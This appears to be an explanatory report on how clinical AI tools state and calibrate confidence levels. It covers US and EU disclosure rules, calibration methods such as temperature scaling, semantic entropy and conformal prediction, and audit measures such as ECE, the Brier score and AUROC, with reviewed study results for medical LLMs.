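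That claim is plausible, since the rule allowed developers to put the attributes behind a link and many clinicians want detail only on request. But it comes from the companies that had to prepare the attributes, and it concerns clinical users. A hospital committee might read the attributes closely just once, before deciding whether to switch a tool on, so low use by clinicians would not show that the committee could do without them.

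ONC also argues that functions already widespread in the market will survive without a certification requirement, citing the high share of hospitals with certified records. This argument is more convincing for long-established functions, such as recording a family health history, than for source attributes, which had been required for less than two years.

Before the rule became final, the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements as they were, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospital and clinician groups argued they would have to vet AI themselves without standardized disclosures. Commenters on the rule as a whole expected that providers would have to verify what products could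 do and negotiate to keep functions that certification had guaranteed. Some feared that developers would sell those functions back to providers as premium features.

ONC replied that customers were probably already paying for such functions, and that separate charges would at least let them see the price. It assumes developers will invest their savings in new technology rather than cut their prices. The agency may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, but has not committed to new disclosure requirements.

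Developers can keep publishing the attributes voluntarily, and hospitals can ask for them in contracts. A large hospital system has the bargaining power and staff to do this, but a small rural hospital may not.

### The EU AI Act

In the European Union, a good explanation does not exempt software from regulation. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess under EU device law, or a safety component of such a device. Device law generally requires this assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so the apixaban software would probably be high-risk even with all five fields filled in.

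Article 13 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, here the hospital or practice using the system, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The systems must come with instructions that state the intended purpose, the expected accuracy, the circumstances that could affect that accuracy, and foreseeable risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe performance for particular groups of patients and specify the input data.

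One item in Article 13 requires the instructions to describe, "where applicable", the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A developer whose system can generate explanations must tell the hospital about this, but the item does not require developers to build the feature or explain each recommendation.

Article 14 covers human oversight. The provider must supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override the output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Like the fourth US criterion, Article 14 describes what the system must enable people to do and does not specify what a doctor should see on the screen.

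Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. A patient could ask the hospital what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. But the right covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. That list does not include medical devices as a category, but it does include triage of emergency patients, so Article 86 could apply to a score like the one the Toronto emergency staff imagined if the decision had a serious enough effect on the patient. It would not ordinarily apply to the apixaban advice. Even when Article 86 applies, the patient receives the explanation after the decision, too late to help the clinician make it.

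The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses and in August 2027 for regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Articles 13 and 14 may stop applying directly to medical devices before then. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of EU device law that would move devices from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. The two articles do not apply directly to products in Section B, though the Commission could write similar requirements into device law. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU must both agree to the proposal before it becomes law.

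### The five fields under each instrument

In the table, "absent" means that the instrument does not cover the field itself, even if it covers something related. The FDA column applies to software whose makers seek the exemption from device regulation, and the HTI-1 column applies to predictive tools until December 28, 2026.

| Field | FDA guidance | HTI-1 | HTI-5 | EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 |
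|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level | Absent; validation results recommended, model-level | Absent; performance measures required, model-level | Absent | Absent; accuracy figures required, model-level |
| Evidence | Recommended, model-level and case-level | Required, model-level: studies of the tool's effect on outcomes, if available | Absent | Absent |
| Assumptions | Recommended, model-level and case-level | Required, model-level | Absent | Required, model-level |
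| Data recency | Recommended, model-level: date or version of guidelines; case-level in one example | Required, model-level: how often the developer updates the tool | Absent | Required, model-level: maintenance and software updates |
| What would change the advice | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

None of these instruments calls for the probability that a particular recommendation is correct. The accuracy figures they call for describe the model as a whole and cannot substitute for this probability. The closest provision is the FDA's recommendation to show what is known and unknown about the patient. A doctor would then see, for example, that the creatinine is missing, but she would have to judge for herself how much this lowers the chance that the advice is right.

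None of the regulators asks for software to show what would change its advice, although the FDA's kidney disease example comes close. If the apixaban software showed in the same way how the patient's data match the label's criteria, the doctor could use the label's cutoffs to work out what would change the recommendation. A statistical model has no published cutoffs. The key variables that the FDA found missing from the mammography tool would show a doctor which inputs mattered, but not how much an input would have to change before the software recommended something else.

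## How a confidence level is produced

Developers decide for themselves whether to show a confidence level and how to calculate it. This is fairly easy with an image classifier, because it gives every option a score and a standard formula turns the scores into percentages. An LLM writes text, and developers can get a number from it in several ways. A program that only applies the apixaban label has no score to convert, so its 92% would have to come from an audit of earlier recommendations, preferably ones with similar gaps in the patient's record.

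### Softmax and temperature

The neural network in a classifier ends by giving each option a raw score, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax formula converts these scores into percentages that add up to 100. Developers often include a temperature, T, which divides every score before the conversion:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zₖ is the raw score of option k, pₖ is its probability, and exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. The sum runs over all the options. A temperature of 1 gives ordinary softmax.

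Suppose a network gives three diagnoses scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 0:

| Temperature | First diagnosis | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 16% | 10% |
| 2 | 54% | 26% | 20% |

A higher temperature spreads the probability out, and a temperature below 1 concentrates it. At 0.5, the first diagnosis would get 94%. Temperature scaling changes the confidence level but not the recommendation, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

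Many networks need this correction because training makes them overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) suggests that this happens because a network that already classifies nearly all its training cases correctly can still reduce its training penalty by moving its percentages closer to 100%, even if its accuracy on new cases doesn't justify them.

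To choose the temperature, a developer sets aside cases with known answers that the network did not train on and finds the temperature that gives the lowest average penalty on them. The penalty for each case is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. In the example, going from temperature 1 to 2 raises the penalty by 0.30 if the first diagnosis is correct, but lowers it by 0.70 if the third is. If the network gave these scores to 100 set-aside patients, of whom 54 had the first diagnosis, 26 the second and 20 the third, the best temperature would be about 2.

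Temperature scaling takes little computing and few cases. *CaliDent-Net*, which classifies dental X-rays, used 190 images. But one temperature applies to every patient, so it can't pick out the individual cases the network gets wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, a review, makes the same point about all corrections of this kind. These corrections can also make calibration worse. In *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Imaging via Mamba State Space Models*, temperature scaling halved the calibration error of one network for skin images but increased the error of another that was already well calibrated.

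A temperature fitted at one hospital may not suit another, which is a bigger problem. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on one collection of chest X-rays and tested them on another. The networks were underconfident on the 202 held-out images from the first collection, so the best temperatures were below 1. On the second collection, those temperatures raised the average confidence in wrong predictions for both networks and both conditions, in one case from 72% to 76%. Some increase was inevitable, because a temperature below 1 raises confidence in every prediction, right or wrong. But the increase brought no benefit, as overall calibration hardly changed.

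*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026) reports a similar problem with images of white blood cells. The models were already well calibrated on the original images, so the best temperature was about 1, which changes almost nothing. On images from other sources, confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 35 percentage points. The original temperature reduced this gap only to 32 points, while temperatures fitted to labeled images from the new sources reduced it to 7. A hospital that installs a classifier therefore needs its own labeled cases to calibrate it, and probably new ones whenever it changes its scanner.

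### Token probabilities

An LLM also uses softmax, but to choose its next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model calculates a probability for each token it could write next. If the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test, the probability of that letter can serve as the confidence level without extra runs of the model.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared token probability with the confidence each model stated when asked, using nine models and 2,522 questions from US medical licensing exams. Token probability was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-4o, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher token probability than a randomly chosen wrong answer about 87% of the time, compared with about 70% for stated confidence.

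Most clinical recommendations are longer than one letter, which makes the calculation less reliable. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", a phrase of five tokens. The model gave the first token, "Ant", a low probability, but gave the other four high probabilities because they followed from the first. The average was therefore 75%, although the first token had effectively determined the diagnosis.

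Multiplying the probabilities avoids this but penalizes long names. If the first of five tokens has a probability of 20% and the others 95% each, the average is 80% and the product is 16%. A correct diagnosis can also score poorly because the probability is split among the different ways the model could word it. *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research reporting that token probabilities become less reliable after developers train a model on human preferences.

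### Asking the model for a number

The simplest method is to ask the LLM for a confidence level from 0 to 100 along with its answer. This works with any model and adds only a few words to the output. But the LLM generates the number the same way as the rest of its text, and ordinary training does little to make that number match the model's accuracy. The models that Bentegeac and colleagues tested typically gave figures above 80, in multiples of five, whether they were right or wrong.

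Ren and colleagues had more encouraging results when they gave models increasing amounts of the information in a case, from 1% to 100%, and asked for a diagnosis at each stage. GPT-4.1's average stated confidence rose almost exactly in line with its accuracy. This is consistent with the exam results, because average confidence can rise as models get more information even if right and wrong diagnoses at each stage get similar figures. On cases adapted from the same US exam questions, Ren and colleagues also found that stated confidence was poor at identifying wrong answers.

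MedConf is a proposed method for producing a confidence level in a more structured way. The LLM makes a diagnosis, retrieves 15 passages about it from medical sources, and lists the symptoms a patient should have. It then marks each symptom as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient has said, and gives a score that accounts for each symptom's importance. In one example, a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the LLM diagnoses appendicitis. The score is only 30 out of 100 because the patient hasn't mentioned other important symptoms.

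MedConf did better than the 27 existing methods in the team's own tests on 583 cases. The LLM still generates the final number, so the score isn't necessarily a calibrated probability. However, a doctor can ask about the specific symptoms that MedConf lists as missing.

### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

LLMs usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A developer can ask the question ten times and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence level. If seven of the ten answers are the same, the confidence level is 70%.

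*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 94 multiple-choice cases with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and the older GPT-4o. One of its measures also accounts for the minority answers, using entropy, which is higher when answers are more scattered. With five options and seven matching answers out of ten, this measure gives 62% if the other three answers are the same as each other and 42% if they are all different. Neither figure is a probability of being right until someone has compared such scores with results on cases whose correct answers are known.

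Han and colleagues also multiplied each answer's share of the runs by its average stated confidence. An answer given in seven of ten runs with an average stated confidence of 90% would score 63%. Only this measure had a statistically significant relationship to accuracy in all four models. The team devised it on the same 94 cases, though, so it needs testing on others.

The main drawback of repeated runs is the time and money they take. About ten runs were enough for stable results, but GPT-5 averaged 71 seconds for one run and nearly 16 minutes for ten. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the cost.

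In free text, a simple count treats "pulmonary embolism" and "a clot in the lung" as different answers. Semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing, usually with a second language model that checks whether each answer implies the other. Suppose ten differently worded answers fall into groups of six, three and one. The entropy of the wordings is 3.3 bits, the maximum for ten answers. The entropy of the meanings is 1.3 bits, which better reflects the model's uncertainty about the diagnosis.

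Grouping "heart failure" with "heart failure with preserved ejection fraction" may hide a difference that affects treatment, but separating them may exaggerate the model's uncertainty.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

Repeated samples come from the same model and the same patient record, so they are not independent opinions. Ren and colleagues describe a patient whose only symptom is a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, but a model trained on far more text about flu may output "flu" nearly every time. The agreement then reflects the training data rather than the patient's chance of having flu.

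A gap in the record has the same effect. If the record doesn't mention that the patient on apixaban has started ritonavir, all ten samples may recommend 5 mg. Taking 100 samples would not help, because more samples only reduce the effect of random variation between answers.

Gemini 3 Pro was slightly less accurate with majority voting over 20 runs than with a single run, which Han and colleagues suggest is because it repeated its errors. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, confidence based on agreement between samples was also too high for models with low accuracy, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Disagreement between runs is therefore much more useful as a warning than agreement is as evidence that an answer is right.

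### Learning confidence from past errors

Developers can also train a small, separate classifier to estimate the probability that an LLM's answer is correct. They run the LLM on questions with known answers, mark each response right or wrong, and train the classifier on the results. Its inputs might be the question and answer, how closely the LLM's answers agree when it is asked the same question several times, or the LLM's internal activity.

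Once trained, the classifier adds little work per recommendation, but training it takes many marked answers. It may also learn which topics were difficult in the training set and not recognize a new type of error. If the vendor updates the LLM, its errors may differ from the old ones, so the developer would have to collect new ones.

A different approach is to train the LLM to state more accurate confidence levels. Senoglu and colleagues trained two small open models that answer questions about medical images. They ran each of 4,000 training questions ten times in each of four versions, which combined the real image or a black one with the original answer options or altered ones. The target confidence was the share of correct answers. If a model got seven out of ten right, there was no penalty for stating 70%, but the penalty for stating 90% was (0.9 − 0.7)², or 0.04.

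Other parts of the training kept the answers from changing too much and taught the models to lower their confidence when losing the image made them less accurate. The preparation took about 160,000 runs, but the finished model needs only one run per question. Stated confidence became more accurate on average across three sets of questions. On the hardest set, where the models were right only about a fifth of the time, their confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

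### What closed models allow

The choice of method depends partly on what the vendor makes available:

| Method | Access needed | Extra work per recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | Answers only | A few extra words |
| Repeated sampling | Answers only | About ten runs |
| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities in the usual version; answers only if it counts them | About ten runs, plus grouping |
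| Separate correctness predictor | Answers only, or internal activity | One small calculation |
| Model trained to state confidence | The model's weights, or a vendor that offers the training | A few extra words |

Ren and colleagues compared 27 existing methods, 16 of which need internal information from the model, and ran only the other 11 on GPT-4.1. A closed model may still provide token probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues got them from OpenAI but had to leave out Claude and Gemini, whose interfaces did not supply them in 2024. Developers need to check whether each model and version provides them.

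Recent medical studies of closed models mostly use stated confidence, repeated sampling or both. Han and colleagues (2026) used only these two methods. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) used the stated confidence of 12 LLMs. Commercial products may use different methods.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of options instead of a confidence level for one. The set comes with a guarantee about how often it will contain the right answer. In the split version, a developer who permits a 10% error rate could proceed as follows:

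1. Set aside 99 calibration cases with known diagnoses that played no part in training.
2. Give each case a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct diagnosis. If the model gave it 74%, the score is 0.26.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. The general rule is to add one to the number of cases, multiply by the required success rate, and round up: (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.
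4. For a new patient, score every possible diagnosis in the same way and keep those at or below the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. In the softmax example at temperature 1, it would contain the first two diagnoses, at 74% and 16%, and leave out the third.

The set is guaranteed to contain the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time. This assumes that the new case resembles the calibration cases, in the sense that all 100 cases were equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new patient's score for the correct diagnosis is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor model may produce sets that are too long to be useful.

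The 90% is an average over patients and over possible samples of calibration cases. With only 99 calibration cases, the true rate for a particular cut-off could easily be 87% or 93%. The rate can also differ between groups of patients. If the set contains the right diagnosis for 95% of 900 patients with common conditions and 45% of 100 patients with rare ones, the overall rate is still 90%. A set with a single diagnosis doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of being right, because the guarantee covers sets of all sizes together.

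Developers can calculate separate cut-offs for different groups, but they need enough calibration cases in each. A new scanner or a different mix of patients breaks the assumption, so the guarantee no longer applies. Free-text answers are also difficult because the LLM may never suggest the correct diagnosis.

### From a number to a label

A developer might use "high" for confidence of at least 90%, "moderate" for 70% to 89%, and "low" for anything less. The 92% in the apixaban example would then be "high". Such labels are quick to read, but they make 89% and 90% look further apart than 90% and 99%. Showing the number alongside the label avoids this.

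The cut-offs only make sense if the numbers are calibrated. In the study by Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-3.5's answers were right only 73% of the time when its token probability was above 98%. A developer who labelled these answers "high confidence" based on the raw probability would mislead clinicians.

Bentegeac and colleagues chose the cut-offs that maximized Youden's J, which is the share of right answers above the cut-off minus the share of wrong answers above it. For GPT-4o's token probabilities, 79% of right answers and 13% of wrong answers were above the cut-off, a difference of 66 percentage points. The cut-off rounded to 100%, so a clinician looking at whole percentages couldn't have told which side of it some answers were on.

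A confidence cut-off for acting on advice should account for how much harm a mistake does, which Youden's J does not. It can be calculated in a similar way to a decision threshold. If following a wrong recommendation does nine times as much harm as following a right one does good, the expected harm and benefit balance at a confidence of 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. If the harm and benefit are equal, they balance at 50%. A hospital might therefore want a higher cut-off for an anticoagulant dose than for a suggestion to book a follow-up visit.

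### When to withhold a recommendation

A system can show no recommendation when its confidence is below the cut-off, which prevents some errors but also loses correct advice. GPT-4o's exam results give an idea of the trade-off. The model was right on 89% of the questions, so the figures per 1,000 would be roughly as follows:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off: shown | 703 | 14 |
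| Below the cut-off: withheld | 187 | 96 |

Withholding would remove most of the errors, and 98% of the remaining answers would be right. But it would also remove about two right answers for every wrong one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how well clinicians would manage those cases on their own. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers appear to have chosen the cut-off using the same questions.

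Software may need to withhold advice for reasons other than low confidence. If creatinine is missing and the software fills in a typical value, it may report high confidence in a dose that isn't based on the patient's own kidney function. A rule requiring a creatinine result would prevent this. The software could also withhold advice when a conformal set contains conflicting treatments, or when the patient is outside the group the developer tested it on. Some of the Dutch clinicians wanted to decide for themselves whether to use the advice for patients outside that group, so a warning may sometimes be better than a block.

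A message such as "No dose recommended: no creatinine result on record" is better than a blank screen, which can falsely reassure clinicians. From the message, the doctor can see that the software has not assessed the patient and which test to order.

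## How a confidence level is checked

To check a confidence level, a developer or hospital collects past recommendations, decides which were correct, and compares the share of correct ones with the stated confidence level. Deciding what counts as correct is harder than the arithmetic, and that choice can affect the result more than switching to a different model would.

### Deciding what counts as correct

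A diagnosis can be checked against what doctors find later from a biopsy, a follow-up visit or another type of scan. But doctors only biopsy patients with suspicious findings, so an audit restricted to biopsied patients leaves out most of the easy cases. Even a biopsy doesn't always settle the diagnosis. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) notes that in dermatology, where tissue examination is the gold standard, agreement is only moderate. The patient's outcome is a poor standard for checking treatment advice, since patients can bleed on the correct dose of apixaban.

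Many audits use experts instead. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 167 datasets for testing eye-imaging software and found that the standard usually came from people grading the same images as the software. One grader labeled 17% of the datasets, two graders labeled 26%, and three or more labeled 25%. The rest did not specify a number. More graders help. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021), six radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays. Their majority votes were more reproducible than individual readings for all six findings, and discussion improved the results further for some findings.

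Whoever checks the software still needs a rule for deciding when its answer matches the panel's. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) used 78 cases that three dermatologists had each diagnosed from patients' own photos, and compared each model with two of the dermatologists at a time. Gemini 3 Flash was right 68% of the time if any of its diagnoses (up to three) matched any diagnosis from either dermatologist, but 29% of the time if its first diagnosis had to match the pair's top-ranked one. The remaining dermatologist scored 74% and 29% by the same rules. Both rules counted near misses as wrong, so a model that recognized a fungal infection but chose the category for the wrong part of the body got no credit.

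Leaving out the cases that experts disagree about makes software look more accurate. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye et al., 2024) reports that a dermatology system's top three diagnoses included the right one in 82% of clinic cases where the panel was unanimous, but in 63% where all the panelists disagreed.

A guideline or drug label gives a clear answer, but auditors can easily apply it in a circular way. If they calculate the correct apixaban dose from the same record the software used, they will agree with any program that does the arithmetic properly, even if the patient no longer weighs the recorded 58 kg. To find an error in the recorded weight, they need to weigh the patient again.

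The standard also depends on how much information the experts have. *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD* (Rothaus, Grün and colleagues, 2026) evaluates software that recommends whether to inject a drug into the eye of a patient with a retinal disease. The software sees only the current scan, while the specialists also had earlier scans and the patient's notes. Its accuracy was 83.2% against the specialists' routine decisions and 85.5% against a panel of senior specialists. It reached 92.9% after the researchers adjusted its cut-off and left out certain cases, including those where the panel had needed information that the software lacked. The last figure shows how well the software reads scans, but it excludes patients whom a clinic would still have to treat.

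Checking only disagreements is another way to overestimate accuracy. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, a study of software for finding clots in the lungs, counted a case as correct whenever the software and the radiologist agreed, so it could not detect a clot that both had missed. Rothaus and colleagues rechecked 25 of their 357 agreements, and the panel overturned one. At that rate, the other 332 would contain about 13 more shared errors, though a single case is weak evidence for an estimate.

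### An audit of 1,000 recommendations

Suppose an auditor has settled on a standard and applied it to 1,000 recommendations from one system, which uses three confidence labels. A reliability table sets the stated confidence beside the actual accuracy:

| Label | Stated confidence | Recommendations | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 92% | 500 | 420 | 84% | 8 points |
| Moderate | 75% | 300 | 216 | 72% | 3 points |
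| Low | 50% | 200 | 96 | 48% | 2 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of recommendations in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of recommendations in group b, and n is the total. The vertical bars mean that the sign of the gap doesn't matter. For this audit:

ECE = 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.053

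On average, stated confidence differs from accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. The table shows that the system is overconfident at every level, but the ECE does not show the direction of the error.

When a system gives percentages instead of labels, analysts usually sort them into ten equal ranges, such as 80% to 90%. This works badly if nearly all the percentages are close to 100, because most ranges are then almost empty. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) therefore also reports a version in which every group contains the same number of answers.

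An ECE of 0.053 may seem acceptable, but it is an average over everyone in the audit. Suppose the 500 "high" recommendations came from two hospitals:

| Hospital | "High" recommendations | Correct | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 360 | 90% | 87% to 93% |
| B | 100 | 60 | 60% | 50% to 69% |

Recommendations labelled "high" confidence were correct 90% of the time at hospital A and 60% of the time at hospital B. The stated 92% is within hospital A's interval, so the label may be accurate there. Hospital B's small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty, but even the top of its interval is far below 92%. A doctor at hospital B who skips checking a recommendation because it is labelled "high" will miss errors in about four of every ten such recommendations.

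Pooling results across hospitals can completely hide a problem at one of them. If 384 of the 400 recommendations at hospital A had been correct and 76 of the 100 at hospital B, the total would have been 460 out of 500, or 92%. The gap in the "high" row would have been zero, even though the label overstated accuracy at hospital B by 16 points.

### The Brier score, slope and intercept

The Brier score measures the error in each recommendation's confidence, so the recommendations don't need to be grouped. The analyst subtracts 1 from the stated probability if the recommendation was correct, or 0 if it was wrong, squares the result, and averages the squares. In the audit, each correct "high" recommendation adds (0.92 − 1)² = 0.0064, and each wrong one adds 0.92² = 0.8464. The Brier score for all 1,000 recommendations is 0.181. Lower scores are better, and a system that always stated 50% would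 score 0.25. Difficult questions tend to produce worse scores, so Brier scores from different question sets are hard to compare.

The calibration slope and intercept describe the kind of error. Both use log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 for a probability of 50%, 1.10 for 75% and 2.44 for 92%. To find the slope, an analyst uses logistic regression to fit this line:

log-odds of being correct = a + b × log-odds of stated confidence

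The slope is b, and its ideal value is 1. The stated figures are too extreme if the slope is below 1 and too moderate if it is above 1. To find the intercept, the analyst usually fixes b at 1 and chooses the value of a that makes the predicted number of correct recommendations equal the observed number. The ideal intercept is 0, and a negative value means the system is overconfident on average. In the audit, the slope is about 0.70 and the intercept about −0.35.

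*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a methods guide, recommends reporting these measures with confidence intervals alongside a calibration plot. It advises against the older Hosmer-Lemeshow test because the result depends on how the data are arbitrarily grouped and doesn't show the size or direction of the error.

The retinal software is an example of figures that are too moderate. It displays disease activity as a percentage, which a doctor could easily mistake for the probability that the patient needs an injection. Rothaus and colleagues estimated that a reading of 64% corresponded to an 80% chance that the specialist would inject, and a reading of 33% to a 20% chance. Those two points imply a slope of about 2.2.

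### Separating right answers from wrong ones

A perfectly calibrated system can still be useless for deciding which recommendations to check. In the audit, 732 of the 1,000 recommendations were correct. If the system had given all 1,000 a confidence of 73.2%, its ECE would have been zero, but a clinician would have had no reason to check one recommendation before another. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about confidence in general.

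A second test, discrimination, is therefore necessary. The usual measure is the AUROC (or AUC), which here is the chance that a correct recommendation has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The three labels in the audit have an AUROC of 0.67, while stating 73.2% for every recommendation gives 0.5. The Brier score also partly captures discrimination, which is why the constant figure scores 0.196, worse than the labels' 0.181, despite its perfect calibration.

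A model can also have good discrimination but poor calibration. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), the small model gpt-4.1-nano was right on 93.5% of 108 diagnostic questions but stated an average confidence of only 78.4%. Its ECE was 0.151, much worse than in the audit, but its AUROC was 0.876. That AUROC is uncertain because the model made only seven mistakes.

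Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. If recommendations given 92% confidence are correct only 84% of the time, a developer can change the displayed number to 84%, but that won't make the confidence levels any better at separating correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

Discrimination can help decide which cases to send to a specialist. Rothaus and colleagues tried this with the retinal software, passing on cases with middling scores, from 33 to 64. The software would have been wrong in 22 of those 89 cases (25%), compared with 25 of the other 323 (8%). They set the score limits using the same patients, so the difference may be smaller in others.

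### Results for language models

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLMs on 2,000 questions each and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance exams, with 100 from each of 20 specialties. The figures below are averages across the specialties.

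| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Accuracy was a poor guide to calibration, as Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but the second worst calibrated. Calibration varied even more by specialty than by model, with an average ECE of 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Some of that difference could be noise, because each specialty had only 100 questions, and chance gaps between confidence and accuracy in small groups of answers add to the ECE instead of cancelling out.

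The ECE includes underconfidence as well as overconfidence, so an ECE of 0.10 doesn't imply that at least one recommendation in ten is confidently wrong, which is how Boie and colleagues interpret it. For gpt-4.1-nano, the ECE was 0.151 even though fewer than 7% of its answers were wrong.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o on 500 questions from the same collection. GPT-5 was 82.8% accurate, with an average confidence of 80.9% and an ECE of 0.040. GPT-4o was 78.4% accurate, with an average confidence of 90.9% and an ECE of 0.119. Mistral-7B, a small open model, was right half the time, with an average stated confidence of 99%.

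The researchers then replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19% of the time, and its ECE rose to 0.600. GPT-4o chose it 38% of the time and had an ECE of 0.486. Although GPT-5 scored worse on both measures, it gave wrong answers with high confidence in only 19% of cases, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. Confident wrong answers are the errors most likely to mislead a doctor.

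The test is also open to question. It kept all the patient's details and left out only the right option, so a model that could identify the right answer could reasonably reject the claim that there was too little information to find it. "None of the above" would have been a fairer option.

In the older results from Bentegeac and colleagues, Brier scores for stated confidence ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.42 for the small model Phi-3-Mini. Larger models tend to be better calibrated in several of these studies, but a hospital can't assume this applies to the model it is buying.

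Verbal labels need the same checks as percentages. *From Answers to Arguments* (2026) tested "low", "medium" and "high" labels on 50 cases, running each case five times. For a model with ordinary training, accuracy varied little between labels, and 17.4% of all its answers were wrong but marked "high". A different training method reduced this to 3.1%. However, 50 cases is a small sample, and running each case five times doesn't add more patients.

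### Results for image-and-text models

For the two small models that Senoglu and colleagues trained to state their confidence more accurately, the table shows the results on each set of multiple-choice questions before and after training:

| Model and question set | Accuracy before | ECE before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, OmniMedVQA | 71% | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.63 → 0.93 |
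| MedGemma-4B, PMC-VQA | 46% | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.53 → 0.64 |
| MedGemma-4B, MedXpertQA | 24% | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.49 → 0.51 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, OmniMedVQA | 59% | 0.381 → 0.136 | 0.57 → 0.88 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, PMC-VQA | 49% | 0.504 → 0.058 | 0.52 → 0.70 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, MedXpertQA | 20% | 0.790 → 0.314 | 0.50 → 0.49 |

The first row shows why one measure is not enough. The training made MedGemma's ECE on OmniMedVQA slightly worse, but a doctor would find the model's confidence levels much more useful afterwards. Before training, its average confidence was 83% for right answers and 76% for wrong ones. After training, the averages were 72% and 32%.

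The untrained model's ECE on OmniMedVQA was fairly low partly by chance. Its confidence was high on every question set, and OmniMedVQA was the easiest, so its accuracy there was closer to its confidence. On MedXpertQA, where both models did about as well as guessing among four options, its high confidence produced very large calibration errors.

Dolphin and Knowles tested the stated confidence of GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 318 cases with patients' own photos. Of the diagnoses that Gemini rated 5 out of 5 for confidence, 67% had been listed by at least one dermatologist, compared with 47% for GPT-4o-mini. Dolphin and Knowles call this overconfidence, but the evidence is fairly weak because it relies on their own reading of 5 out of 5 as a claim of 100% certainty.

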